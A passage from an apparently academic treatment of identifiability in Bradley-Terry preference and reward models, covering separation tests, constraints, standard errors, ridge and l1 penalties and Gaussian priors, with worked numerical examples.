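The fit predicts that B is certain to beat C, even though nobody compared them, because B beat A once and A won both of its comparisons with C. Those two wins are very weak evidence for such a certain prediction. If A's true chance of beating C were only 70%, A would still win both comparisons almost half the time.

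The gap between A and D is the gap between A and C minus the gap between D and C. Both gaps grow without limit, so their difference can be anything. This resembles the free constants of a disconnected graph, but here more answers to the same questions will eventually resolve it. As soon as C has beaten A and D once each, the win graph is strongly connected and all the scores are finite.

Butler and Whelan's labels blur this difference. They classify data as quasi-completely separated if some pairs have chains of wins in both directions and others have none in either. The earlier four-item example fits that description, because A and B beat each other, C and D beat each other, and no comparison links the two pairs. But no direction that agrees with all the answers has a positive product with any comparison in that example, and the likelihood has infinitely many finite maximisers. Butler and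 Whelan's rule assigns the correct probabilities to the example, but the label is wrong if "separated" means that no finite estimate exists.

A strongly connected win graph is also not enough to guarantee a finite estimate once the model has features in addition to the separate scores. Suppose the annotators in the earlier example, who see A before B, B before C, and C before A, now always choose the answer that appears first. The wins run in a circle, so the win graph is strongly connected and the model with scores alone has a finite estimate. If we add a feature for appearing first, the direction that raises only its weight has a product of 1 with every comparison, so the data are completely separated. Adding a feature can create separation but not remove it, because every old direction is still available with a zero for the new weight.

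When all items share the same advantage from appearing first, Butler and Whelan repeat the graph search instead of running it once. They treat an item appearing first and the same item appearing second as two separate items, and the gap between the two must be the same for every item. An inequality learned about one item's gap therefore applies to all of them, which can create new chains, so the search is repeated until nothing changes. A general set of features needs a different test.

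### One label per pair

Typical reward-model data fail Ford's condition. If each response appears in only one pair, each pair has one label, and each response has a free score, then $v$ can assign 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one without conflict. Every comparison then has a product of 1, so the data are completely separated whatever the annotators answered. The training loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero, even with random labels.

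Even with several labels per pair, there may be no finite estimate. MultiPref, for example, has four annotations per comparison. If each annotator independently had a 75% chance of preferring the better response, all four would agree on about 32% of pairs. With free scores and isolated pairs, a single unanimous pair rules out a finite estimate, and a dataset with thousands of pairs would almost certainly contain one.

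Shared features allow different pairs to contradict each other, but only if there are enough comparisons. When all the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, the data are always separated, so if the weights are identifiable, a finite estimate needs more comparisons than features. Suppose the answers are coin flips and any $d$ of the difference vectors are linearly independent, where $d$ is the number of features. Cover's counting theorem (1965) then implies that the chance of separation is exactly one half with $2d$ comparisons, or 8,192 comparisons for a last layer with 4,096 features. Annotators' choices that follow the features are usually easier to separate than coin flips, so a developer with real preference data will probably need more.

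### Testing for separation with a linear program

For general features, a linear program finds out whether a separating direction exists. Choose $v$ to

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k\cdot v\qquad\text{subject to}\quad x_k\cdot v\ge0\ \text{for all }k,\quad -1\le v_j\le1\ \text{for all }j .$$

The choice $v=0$ satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least zero. If it is positive, at least one product is positive and none is negative, so the solution is a separating direction. If it is zero, no separating direction exists. The limits on the entries of $v$ keep the maximum finite, and they don't affect the test because we can shrink any separating direction to fit them. When a finite estimate exists, the rank of $X$ determines whether it is unique.

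In the slur example, the program would return a direction with −1 in the slur entry, and large products would identify the 12 comparisons responsible. This is more informative than watching the optimiser. Butler and Whelan note that when an iterative fit reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist. But an optimiser with a loose stopping rule may stop at a large finite weight and report success.

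In their simulations, Li and Xu test for separation with Konis's linear-programming test, using 3,000 simulated sets of answers for each design and sample size. When a set is separated, they substitute the best weights inside a box that extends to 100 times the largest true weight. The error of this substitute depends partly on the size of the box, so they sensibly also compute errors over only the trials in which an estimate exists, although this leaves out the separated sets.

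### How many comparisons make a finite estimate likely?

Lopsided questions are the most likely to leave a weight infinite, because their answers are often unanimous. If annotators choose the better item in a single question with probability $p$, then $m$ independent answers are unanimous with probability $p^m+(1-p)^m$. When $p=0.9$, ten answers are unanimous about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 answers to bring this below 5%. When $p=0.99$, it takes 299.

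If every question has received both possible answers, no separating direction exists for any set of features, because any $v$ with a positive product for one answer has a negative product for the opposite answer. With 100 questions and true odds no more lopsided than 3 to 1, 27 answers to each question keep the chance of separation below 5%. Requiring both answers to every question is usually far stricter than necessary, since answers to different questions can together rule out a separating direction.

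Bong and Rinaldo give a sharper condition for separate scores on a connected comparison graph. Let $\mathcal I$ be the average of $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ over the $n$ comparisons, where $p$ is the true choice probability. This is the Fisher information per comparison, and it is a Laplacian in which lopsided pairs receive little weight. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero because of the common constant. Write $\lambda_2$ for the next smallest, which is low when only a few comparisons, or only very lopsided ones, link one part of the graph to the rest. For $N$ items, they prove that

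$$n\lambda_2\ge2\ln N\quad\text{implies}\quad P(\text{Ford's condition fails})\le\frac{2}{\sqrt N}.$$

Suppose annotators compare each pair of 1,600 items once, which takes about 1.28 million comparisons. The theorem then guarantees a finite estimate with probability at least 95%, provided no pair has true odds more lopsided than about 106 to 1. The condition also covers sparse random graphs, where it recovers the best earlier result that Bong and Rinaldo cite.

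However, the bound on the failure probability is loose. With 100 equally good items and one comparison per pair, the bound is 20%, whereas the actual probability is below one in $10^{27}$. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which graphs are at risk than for estimating the risk.

For scores with varying features, Dong and colleagues consider every group containing at most half the items and divide the number of comparisons that cross its boundary by the number of items in it. They show that if the smallest such ratio grows faster than $\log N$, a unique finite estimate exists with probability approaching 1. They also assume that the true parameters and features are bounded and that the feature differences are random and balanced. For any feature weights, each item in a comparison must have a reasonable chance of having the larger weighted sum of features. A position feature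 would fail this condition if the stronger item always appeared first.

Li and Xu treat a general linear reward and a fixed list of questions. Their theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward is correct, that all the answers are independent, that no compared pair has true odds more lopsided than $B$ to 1, and that the second-moment matrix $M$ is positive definite. It also uses a quantity they call the coherence level,

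$$\mu=\max_k\frac1d\,x_k^\top M^{-1}x_k .$$

The average of $x_k^\top M^{-1}x_k$ over all comparisons is exactly $d$, so $\mu$ is at least 1. It is large when the data depend on a few unusual questions to determine some combination of weights. The theorem states that a unique finite estimate exists with probability at least $1-N^{-c}$, for some constant $c>1$, if

$$n\ge C\,B^3\mu\,d^{3/2}(\ln N)^3,$$

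where $C$ is a constant whose value they don't specify.

The earlier example with differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) shows why coherence matters. If annotators answer both questions equally often, $\mu=1$. If they answer the first only once and the second $n-1$ times, $\mu=n/2$. The right-hand side of the condition then grows as fast as $n$, so more answers to the second question don't help satisfy it. This is the correct result, because the single answer to the first question always leaves the data separated. Either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) agrees with that answer and has a product of zero with all the other differences.

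The theorem's condition is much too demanding to use as a practical sample-size rule. With 4,096 features, 100,000 responses, odds of up to 9 to 1 and the best possible coherence, the right-hand side is about 290 billion comparisons before multiplying by $C$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many datasets far below it will have a finite estimate. A developer can use the linear program to check whether their own dataset has one.

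## Which constraints give a unique answer, and what do they decide?

When a finite estimate exists but $X$ has unidentified directions, the likelihood has infinitely many maximisers. Analysts usually add constraints until only one maximiser is left, such as setting one weight to zero or requiring a leaderboard's scores to sum to zero. Some predictions made from the resulting estimate depend on the constraint as well as on the annotators' answers.

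### When linear constraints are enough

Linear constraints on the weights can be written as $Aw=b$, with one row of $A$ per constraint. If at least one weight vector satisfies all of them, the constrained estimate is unique exactly when no nonzero $v$ satisfies both $Xv=0$ and $Av=0$.

The proof starts with the difference $v$ between any two permitted weight vectors, which satisfies $Av=0$. Since an unconstrained estimate exists, no such $v$ is separating, so a constrained estimate exists too. By the earlier concavity argument, two constrained estimates give the same reward difference on every comparison, so their difference also satisfies $Xv=0$. If only $v=0$ satisfies both equations, the two estimates are the same. If a nonzero $v$ satisfies both, adding any multiple of it to one constrained estimate gives another.

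The null space of $X$ has dimension $q=d-\operatorname{rank}X$, and each constraint removes at most one dimension, so a unique answer needs at least $q$ constraints. If exactly $q$ constraints pass the test, then for every choice of $b$ there is exactly one maximum-likelihood estimate with $Aw=b$. The fit is therefore the same for every $b$, so the annotators' answers cannot provide evidence against the values the analyst chooses. In general, constraints worsen the fit exactly when no maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies them.

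We can also work out how much a given prediction owes to the constraints. If $c$ is a combination of the rows of $X$ and $A$, say $c=X^{\top}a+A^{\top}e$, then

$$c\cdot w=a\cdot(Xw)+e\cdot b .$$

For a determined contrast, we can choose $e=0$, so the constraints don't affect the prediction unless they worsen the fit. For any other $c$, the prediction depends on at least one constraint.

### Six constraints on the same data

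In the earlier example, the answers always differed by (1, 1) in correct claims and length, and every weight vector with $w_1+w_2=\ln3$ is an estimate. Only the direction (1, −1) is unidentified, so one constraint can be enough to make the estimate unique.

| Constraint | Estimates | Pair with difference (1, 1) | Pair with difference (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_2=0$ | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
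| $w_1=w_2$ | (0.55, 0.55) | 75% | 50% |
| $w_1=0$ | (0, 1.10) | 75% | 25% |
| $w_1+w_2=1$ | The whole line | 73% | Any |
| Length of $w$ equal to 1 | (0.99, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.99) | 75% | 71% or 29% |
| Length of $w$ at most 1 | The segment between those two points | 75% | 29% to 71% |

The top three constraints fit the data equally well but give different predictions about whether annotators prefer a short answer with one more correct claim to an answer that is 100 words longer. The feature difference for this comparison is (1, −1), which equals (1, 1) minus twice (0, 1). The formula above therefore gives log-odds of $\ln3-2w_2$, where $\ln3$ comes from the annotators' choices and $w_2$ is set by the analyst's constraint.

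Requiring $w_1+w_2=1$ leaves the ambiguity as large as before, because (1, −1) satisfies $Av=0$. It also fixes the one combination of weights that the data had already determined, which lowers the log-likelihood slightly, from −2.249 to −2.253.

A sum of one does make sense for the utility that Li and Xu describe, which rises from 0 at the worst level of an attribute to 1 at the best. Each weight is the increase between two neighbouring levels, so the weights sum to one by definition. This normalisation can fix the units if the noise scale $s$ is free. In the two-feature example, a free noise scale would be estimated at $1/\ln3\approx0.91$, which would restore the 75% fit but still not determine how to divide the credit between correctness and length.

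Fixing the length of the weight vector is not a linear constraint, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Two estimates remain because a line can cross a circle twice. With two unidentified directions, the estimates form a plane, which can intersect a sphere in a circle of solutions. If the noise scale is also free, fixing the length narrows the estimates even less, because every unit vector with $w_1+w_2>0$ can then reproduce the 75%.

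An upper limit on length gives a unique answer only if it is at most 0.78, the length of the shortest estimate on the line, (0.55, 0.55). A limit of exactly 0.78 selects that point, and a larger one leaves a whole segment of the line. A smaller limit gives a worse fit. At 0.5, for instance, the estimate is (0.35, 0.35), and the model predicts 67% for the compared pairs instead of 75%.

### Reference items and zero sums

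On a leaderboard with a connected comparison graph, only a common shift of all the scores is unidentified. Fixing one item's score at zero therefore gives a unique answer, as does requiring the scores to sum to zero. Dong and colleagues point out that the constraint can also fix the score or the sum at a nonzero value. Requiring two items to have equal scores doesn't work, because a common shift preserves the equality. It also sets the difference between their scores to zero, although the data already determine that difference.

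With $K$ components, we need at least $K$ constraints, so requiring all the scores to sum to zero is not enough if the graph is disconnected. To check a proposed set of $K$ constraints, we add up each constraint's coefficients within each component and put the totals in a $K\times K$ matrix. The scores are unique exactly when this matrix is invertible.

In the earlier four-item example, annotators compared A only with B and C only with D, which fixed the gaps at 1.10 and 0.69. Each row below adds two constraints and keeps the same likelihood:

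| Constraints | Scores of A, B, C, D | Probability of preferring A to C | Claim made by convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D at zero | 1.10, 0, 0.69, 0 | 60% | B and D are equally good |
| A and C at zero | 0, −1.10, 0, −0.69 | 50% | A and C are equally good |
| A and D at zero | 0, −1.10, 0.69, 0 | 33% | A and D are equally good |
| Zero sum within each pair | 0.55, −0.55, 0.35, −0.35 | 55% | The pairs are equally good on average |

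Making the rewards within each pair sum to zero forces both pairs to have the same average reward, though it looks the most neutral of the four constraints because it singles out no item. The result would be badly wrong if A and B were both much better than C and D. Centring the rewards of the responses to each prompt similarly forces the average response to every prompt to be equally good.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds the same pattern in leaderboards for AI agents, where each entry combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent. In an additive version of the analysis, an entry's performance is the sum of a constant, a model effect and a scaffold effect. If shared models and scaffolds connect all the entries, centring each set of effects identifies all differences between models and between scaffolds. An entry whose model and scaffold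 appear nowhere else can't support a common ranking, because setting either effect to zero would credit the other component with the entire result.

### The constraint changes the standard errors

On a connected graph, requiring the scores to sum to zero instead of setting a reference item's score to zero leaves all score differences unchanged but changes the uncertainty reported for each individual score. With item $j$ as the reference, the score of item $i$ is the difference $r_i-r_j$, so its standard error includes the uncertainty about $j$.

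Suppose A and B met 400 times and B and C only 4 times, with even results in both cases. The usual large-sample approximation gives these standard errors:

| Constraint | A | B | C | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B at zero | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Zero sum | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

With C as the reference, the scores of A and B look very uncertain, although the data measure the gap between them precisely.

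Wu and colleagues found this problem in a real survey. In March 2020, members of Carnegie Mellon University's statistics department voted on their favourite online activities during the pandemic. The 52 respondents made 750 comparisons among 21 activities, but only 8 comparisons involved "Virtual Meeting". That activity came first in the dataset, so the R package BradleyTerry2 made it the reference by default. Its score then had no uncertainty, and all the others had very wide confidence intervals. Under a zero-sum constraint, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and the others were relatively narrow.

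Wu and colleagues prove that the zero sum gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint that fixes the level of the scores. If $\hat r$ is the zero-sum estimate and $\hat r^{\alpha}$ is the estimate under $\alpha\cdot r=0$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i^{\alpha})=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i)+N\,\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\alpha\cdot\hat r}{\alpha\cdot\mathbf 1}\right).$$

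(The published proof omits the factor $N$, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The last term is never negative. If the constraint uses a reference item, this term is $N$ times the variance of that item's zero-sum score, so a rarely compared item is the worst choice of reference.

Their advice to use the zero sum is sensible for displaying a list of scores, but it minimises the total variance, not the variance of every score. In the table above, making B the reference gives A a smaller standard error than the zero sum does. It is also unsafe to compare two items by checking whether their zero-sum intervals overlap. The intervals for A and B extend about 0.67 in each direction, so they would overlap even if the scores differed by 0.5, which is five standard errors of the difference. Using the standard error of the difference avoids this problem under any of these constraints.

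The formula for zero-sum standard errors can be seriously misleading on a split graph. Wu and colleagues estimate the variances from the pseudoinverse of the negative Hessian, a substitute for the inverse that leaves out directions of zero curvature. They assume Ford's condition, under which the only such direction is the common shift. The four-item example fails this condition, so the formula also leaves out the free constant between the pairs. It gives a gap of 0.20 between A and C with a standard error of 0.84. With 100 times as many comparisons of the same pairs, the standard error falls to 0.084 and the gap appears statistically significant, even though nobody has compared an item in one pair with an item in the other. Wu and colleagues recommend analysing such groups separately.

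### Dividing credit between features and separate scores

The number of constraints grows when each item has a separate score $u_i$ as well as $d$ fixed features. On a connected graph, this model has $d+1$ unidentified directions, one for the common shift and one for each feature. Fan and colleagues remove them by requiring the separate scores to sum to zero and to be orthogonal to every feature:

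$$\mathbf 1^{\top}u=0,\qquad F^{\top}u=0 .$$

These $d+1$ constraints give a unique answer if the columns of $F$ and the all-ones vector are linearly independent. An unidentified change to the separate scores must be a combination of these vectors, and the constraints require it to be perpendicular to all of them, so it is zero. Because the vectors are linearly independent, the change to the feature weights must then be zero too.

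In Li and Xu's example, the shared feature takes the values 0, 7, 2 and 1, and the unidentified directions are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 7, 2, 1, −1). The constraints are $u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4=0$ and $7u_2+2u_3+u_4=0$. Their left-hand sides equal (4, 10) for the first direction and (10, 54) for the second. These vectors are linearly independent, so no nonzero combination of the directions satisfies both constraints, and the estimate is unique.

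As in the earlier regression formula, the orthogonality constraint gives the features as much credit as possible. If long answers are better for an unmeasured reason, the constraint attributes that advantage to length. The data can't test this attribution, because $d+1$ is the minimum number of constraints needed for a unique answer.

*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* replaces orthogonality with the assumption that at most $k$ of the $N$ items have nonzero separate scores. Under a non-degeneracy condition on the features, this identifies the model if

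$$2k+d+1\le N .$$

The bound comes from comparing two descriptions of the same rewards, each with at most $k$ exceptions. At least $N-2k$ items are exceptions in neither description, so the features alone explain their rewards in both. If $N-2k \ge d+1$, these items determine the $d$ feature weights and the constant, so the descriptions agree.

The two assumptions can give very different weights. Take four answers with lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 whose rewards, up to a constant, are 0, 1, 2 and 0. If at most one answer has a separate score, the weight on length must be 1, and the last answer has a separate score of −3. Orthogonality instead gives a weight of 0.1, the least-squares slope. For two new answers that differ by one unit of length and have no separate scores, the predicted preference for the longer one is 73% with a weight of 1 and 52% with a weight of 0.1.

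Unlike orthogonality, sparsity can conflict with the data. If the rewards had been 0, 1, 0 and 1, no straight line would pass through three of the four points, so a line with one exception would fit worse. With enough comparisons, an analyst would notice.

### Li and Xu's identifiable representative

The constraints so far come from knowledge of the problem. Li and Xu also give a method that works for any linear reward. It finds the directions $v$ that are still unidentified, meaning those that satisfy $Xv=0$ and $Av=0$, and requires the weights to be orthogonal to all of them. In the second part of their corollary, they prove that adding these constraints to the existing ones identifies the weights.

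The corollary also says what the new model estimates if the true weights violate the added constraints. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, and let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for the remaining unidentified directions. The representative is

$$\tilde w=w^*-QQ^{\top}w^* .$$

This kind of projection doesn't change the choice probability for any compared pair. By the corollary, no other weight vector in the enlarged model gives the same probabilities. The representative is also the shortest permitted weight vector that gives them, because the subtraction removes a component perpendicular to the rest.

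In the two-feature example, the recipe adds the constraint $w_1=w_2$. If the annotators' true weights were (3.10, −2.00), their representative would be (0.55, 0.55), which predicts 50% for the pair with difference (1, −1) instead of the true 99.4%. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error.

The representative also depends on the units of the features. If we measure length in single words, every difference becomes (1, 100), and the shortest weights that fit are about 0.0001 per correct claim and 0.011 per word. Length then accounts for nearly all of the reward difference, and the prediction for an answer with one more correct claim and 100 fewer words falls to 25%. If we measure length in thousands of words, the prediction rises to 75%. The annotators' choices are identical in all three cases. The representative is a useful label for a set of indistinguishable weights,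 but a developer shouldn't read it as the most likely member of that set.

### Conventions and information

A constraint such as $w_2=0$ is a harmless convention if the analyst reports only determined contrasts. It becomes an assumption about people's preferences once the analyst uses it to predict a choice between a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one.

One way to stay on the safe side is to report quantities that have the same value under every sufficient constraint. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, do this for a model in which chatbots' performances can be correlated. The choice probability depends on the covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$ only through the variance of a difference,

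$$s_{ij}=\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij}.$$

Adding the same number to every entry of $\Sigma$ leaves $s_{ij}$ unchanged. Two chatbots with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0 are indistinguishable from two with variances of 4 and a covariance of 3, but the correlation is 0 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. Ameli and colleagues therefore add constraints to keep the optimisation stable, and interpret dissimilarity measures that they derive from the covariances and show to be unique.

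Other constraints use knowledge about annotators' preferences. A developer who is confident that annotators dislike neither correctness nor length can require both weights to be nonnegative, which narrows the prediction for the difference (1, −1) to between 25% and 75%. That range is still wide, but the constraint rules out the extreme weights in the earlier table.

Known ratings for anchor items can determine how items in different components compare. Suppose a previous study, using the same units, gave B a score of 1.0 and D a score of 0.5. Adding the observed gaps puts A at 2.10 and C at 1.19, so the model predicts that annotators prefer A to C 71% of the time. This prediction depends on the accuracy of the old ratings, which the new data can't check with only one anchor in each component. A third anchor would allow a check. If the earlier study had also rated A at 3.0, its gap from B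 would be 2.0, against a fitted gap of 1.10. Four comparisons are too few to show that a rating is wrong. With 300 wins in 400 comparisons, the discrepancy would be almost eight standard errors, and at least one rating would have to be wrong or on a different scale.

Known quantities can also fix the noise scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a model in which each prompt has its own noise scale and the margins are known in units of reward. The margins remove the usual ambiguity between noise and reward if some combination of comparisons cancels the unknown reward differences but not the margins. For example, suppose two comparisons of the same pair have model scores of $(\Delta-1)/s$ and $(\Delta-2)/s$, where $\Delta$ is the unknown reward difference. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $\Delta$ and leaves $1/s$. A single comparison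 can't be used this way, and most prompts in the paper's training data have only one distinct pair of responses. The theorem therefore can't justify a separate, unrestricted scale for each of those prompts, as the paper acknowledges.

### Anchors for a reward's mean and variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use anchors in a reward model that describes each response by a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The standard deviation is meant to capture disagreement among annotators. If the two responses' utilities are independent and normally distributed, the probability of preferring the first is

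$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Adding a constant to every mean leaves this probability unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. These ambiguities concern the level and scale of the reward, and they remain even if the features are independent and the comparison graph is connected.

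The remedy is to label each response separately, recording whether its utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that it does, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then $z_k=(r-\tau_k)/s$, which gives two equations in two unknowns:

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s z_1 .$$

For example, suppose a response passes a threshold of −1 93% of the time and a threshold of 1 69% of the time. Then $z_1\approx1.5$ and $z_2\approx0.5$, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 2. One threshold would not be enough, since a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 would also give a 93% pass rate at −1.

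The anchor labels determine each response's reward without any comparisons, so they also place answers to different prompts on a common scale. Most existing preference datasets lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues construct them from the scores of another reward model, a language model judge, or a human judge. They subtract the average score and place the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the result. The level and scale of the new reward therefore come from the distribution of the scorer's ratings.

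The proof also assumes that the labels and the preferences reflect the same random utility. A deterministic scorer violates this assumption. It always gives a response the same score, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ are each 0 or 1 and the equations have no finite solution. A network trained on such labels can still output moderate variances, but these partly measure how well it predicts the scorer, which is different from how much annotators disagree.

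Fang and colleagues report that their method recovers both functions in a simulation and outperforms the tested alternatives on four preference datasets and in later policy training. The simulation directly supports the identification result. The gains on real data are harder to interpret because the anchor labels add another model's judgement of every labelled response, which could improve a reward model even without an identifiability problem.

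## What do regularisation, priors and the training algorithm decide?

Software usually returns a single set of weights even when the analyst imposes no constraint on them. If the likelihood has many maximisers, which one the software returns depends on something else, such as a penalty added for stability or the optimiser's starting point.

### A ridge penalty gives one finite answer for any data

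A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the negative log-likelihood. The fit then minimises

$$J_\lambda(w)=-L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda>0 .$$

$J_\lambda$ has exactly one minimiser, whatever the data. Since $-L$ is never negative, $J_\lambda(w)$ is at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. At $w=0$, $J_\lambda$ equals $n\ln2$, so any $w$ with $\lVert w\rVert^2>2n\ln2/\lambda$ gives a larger value than $w=0$. A minimiser therefore exists, by the same argument as for overlapping data. It is unique because $-L$ is convex and the squared length is strictly convex.

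The minimiser has no component along any unidentified direction. Any weight vector $w$ equals $w_{\text{row}}+u$, with $w_{\text{row}}$ in the row space of $X$ and $Xu=0$. Removing $u$ leaves every fitted probability unchanged and reduces the squared length by $\lVert u\rVert^2$, so the minimiser must have $u=0$.

Now suppose that finite maximum-likelihood estimates exist. Let $w^{\circ}$ be the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution, and let $w_\lambda$ be the ridge solution. Since $w_\lambda$ minimises $J_\lambda$,

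$$-L(w_\lambda)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_\lambda\rVert^2\le-L(w^{\circ})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w^{\circ}\rVert^2 .$$

No weights have a higher likelihood than $w^{\circ}$, so the inequality can hold only if $w_\lambda$ is no longer than $w^{\circ}$. The ridge solutions therefore stay bounded as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and every sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. The inequality also implies that the limit of any such subsequence has at least the likelihood of $w^{\circ}$ and is no longer than $w^{\circ}$. Only $w^{\circ}$ satisfies both conditions, so $w_\lambda$ tends to $w^{\circ}$.

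In the two-feature example, where the better-liked answer won 3 of 4 comparisons with difference (1, 1), the solutions are as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Weights | Pair with difference (1, 1) | Pair with difference (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.08, 0.08) | 54% | 50% |
| 1 | (0.34, 0.34) | 66% | 50% |
| 0.1 | (0.52, 0.52) | 74% | 50% |
| Limit at 0 | (0.55, 0.55) | 75% | 50% |

The third column depends on both the annotators' choices and the penalty, but the penalty matters less as the data grows. With 300 wins in 400 comparisons and $\lambda=1$, the weights are already (0.55, 0.55) to two decimal places. The last column is 50% for every penalty and any amount of such data.

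On a leaderboard with free scores, adding the same constant to every score in a connected component doesn't change the fit to the data. A ridge penalty settles the choice of constant by making the scores in each component sum to zero. The penalty in *AI Revealed Preferences* therefore gives all 20 of its task groups the same average score.

When the data are separated, the ridge solutions grow without limit as $\lambda$ falls towards 0. If they stayed bounded, some subsequence would converge to a maximiser of the likelihood, and there isn't one. If annotators had preferred the longer, more correct answer in all 4 comparisons, the fitted probability of that preference would be 81% with $\lambda=1$, 99.4% with $\lambda=0.01$ and 99.99% with $\lambda=0.0001$. Li and Xu make this point about regularisers in general. Under separation, the strength of the regulariser largely determines how far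 the estimate goes in the direction where the likelihood keeps rising.

### The choice depends on the units of the features

The minimum-norm solution satisfies the orthogonality constraints in Li and Xu's recipe, so, like them, it depends on the features' units. Suppose we double the scale of the first feature, for instance by awarding two points per correct claim. The compared pairs now differ by (2, 1), and the limiting weights are the shortest vector with $2w_1+w_2=\ln3$, which is (0.44, 0.22). The pair that used to differ by (1, −1) now differs by (2, −1), so its log-odds are $0.88-0.22=0.66$ and the prediction moves from 50% to 66%.

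In general, multiplying the first feature by $c$ gives this pair limiting log-odds of

$$\ln3\cdot\frac{c^2-1}{c^2+1}.$$

An analyst can obtain any prediction strictly between 25% and 75% by changing the scale of one feature. Credit is divided in proportion to the square of each feature's scale, because a larger feature gets more weight and each unit of that weight has more effect. Doubling the first feature therefore changes the division of credit from 1:1 to 4:1.

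Repeating a feature has a similar effect. If the model includes length twice, the compared pairs differ by (1, 1, 1), and each weight tends to $\ln3/3$. The two length weights now make up two thirds of the total, and the predicted preference for the shorter, more correct answer falls to 41%. Including both a word count and a token count causes roughly the same problem.

Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. The result then depends on how much each feature varies in that particular dataset instead of on the original units. In a neural reward model, the last-layer features have no natural units, and their scales come from earlier training.

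### An absolute-value penalty needs more than sparsity

An $\ell_1$ penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. It often sets many weights to exactly zero, so analysts use it when they expect only a few features to matter, but it doesn't always give a unique set of weights.

In the two-feature example, the sum of the weights' absolute values is the same however a positive total is divided between two nonnegative weights. With a penalty of $0.5(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, the total is $\ln(5/3)\approx0.51$, and every point on the line segment between (0.51, 0) and (0, 0.51) is a solution. The predicted preference probability for the difference (1, −1) can therefore be anything from 37.5% to 62.5%. An algorithm that starts at zero and optimises one weight at a time assigns the whole total to whichever weight it updates first.

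A small change of units breaks the tie and puts all the weight on one feature. If the compared pairs differ by 1.01 in correctness and 1 in length, the penalty puts all the weight on correctness. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the predicted probability that a response with one more correct claim and 100 fewer words is preferred tends to 75%. If the correctness difference is 0.99 instead, all the weight goes to length and the probability tends to 25%.

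Sparsity can still restore identifiability when the features depend on one another in more complicated ways. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several items. The model has a separate score for each item and many features that vary between comparisons, possibly more features than comparisons. The paper assumes that at most $d_0$ features have nonzero weights.

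Their condition uses the Kruskal rank of the matrix of feature differences, after removing from each column the part that separate scores can reproduce. The Kruskal rank is the largest number $r$ such that *every* set of $r$ columns is linearly independent. Under the sparsity assumption, the model is identifiable exactly when the comparison graph is connected and this rank is at least $2d_0$. The factor of 2 appears because two weight vectors with at most $d_0$ nonzero entries each can differ in up to $2d_0$ entries. If they gave the same probabilities, the columns for those entries would be linearly dependent.

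If two features are duplicates, the Kruskal rank is at most 1, so assuming sparsity can't identify which of them matters, even if we know that only one does. It also doesn't help with fixed features in a model with separate scores, because their remaining columns are zero.

For a case where sparsity does help, drop the separate scores and recall the earlier matrix with three features and two questions,

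$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any two columns of the feature-difference matrix are linearly independent, so its Kruskal rank is 2. If only one feature matters, the true choice probabilities determine which one it is and how much it matters. For example, reward differences of 2 and 1 on the two questions must then come from the weights (0, 1, 0). But the weights (2, 0, 1) give the same differences, so this conclusion would be wrong if two features mattered.

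Even when the sparsity assumption is right, the $\ell_1$ penalty may not select the sparse weights. If the true weights in this example are (1, 0, 0), the weights (0, 0.5, −0.5) give the same reward differences and have the same sum of absolute values. Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore need further conditions on the features and the comparison graph to prove that their penalised estimate is unique and accurate with probability approaching 1. They penalise only the feature weights and leave the item scores free, so the graph still has to be connected.

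### A Gaussian prior keeps its uncertainty where the data have none

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with the annotators' choices. Suppose the prior is isotropic Gaussian, which means that the weights are independent with mean zero and a common variance $\tau^2$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density is

$$L(w)-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

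so the most probable weights are the ridge solution with $\lambda=1/\tau^2$.

The full posterior contains more information than this one point. If we again split the weights into $w_{\text{row}}$ and $u$, the prior density is a product of one factor for each part, and the likelihood depends only on $w_{\text{row}}$. The posterior is therefore also a product, and its factor for $u$ is the same as the prior's.

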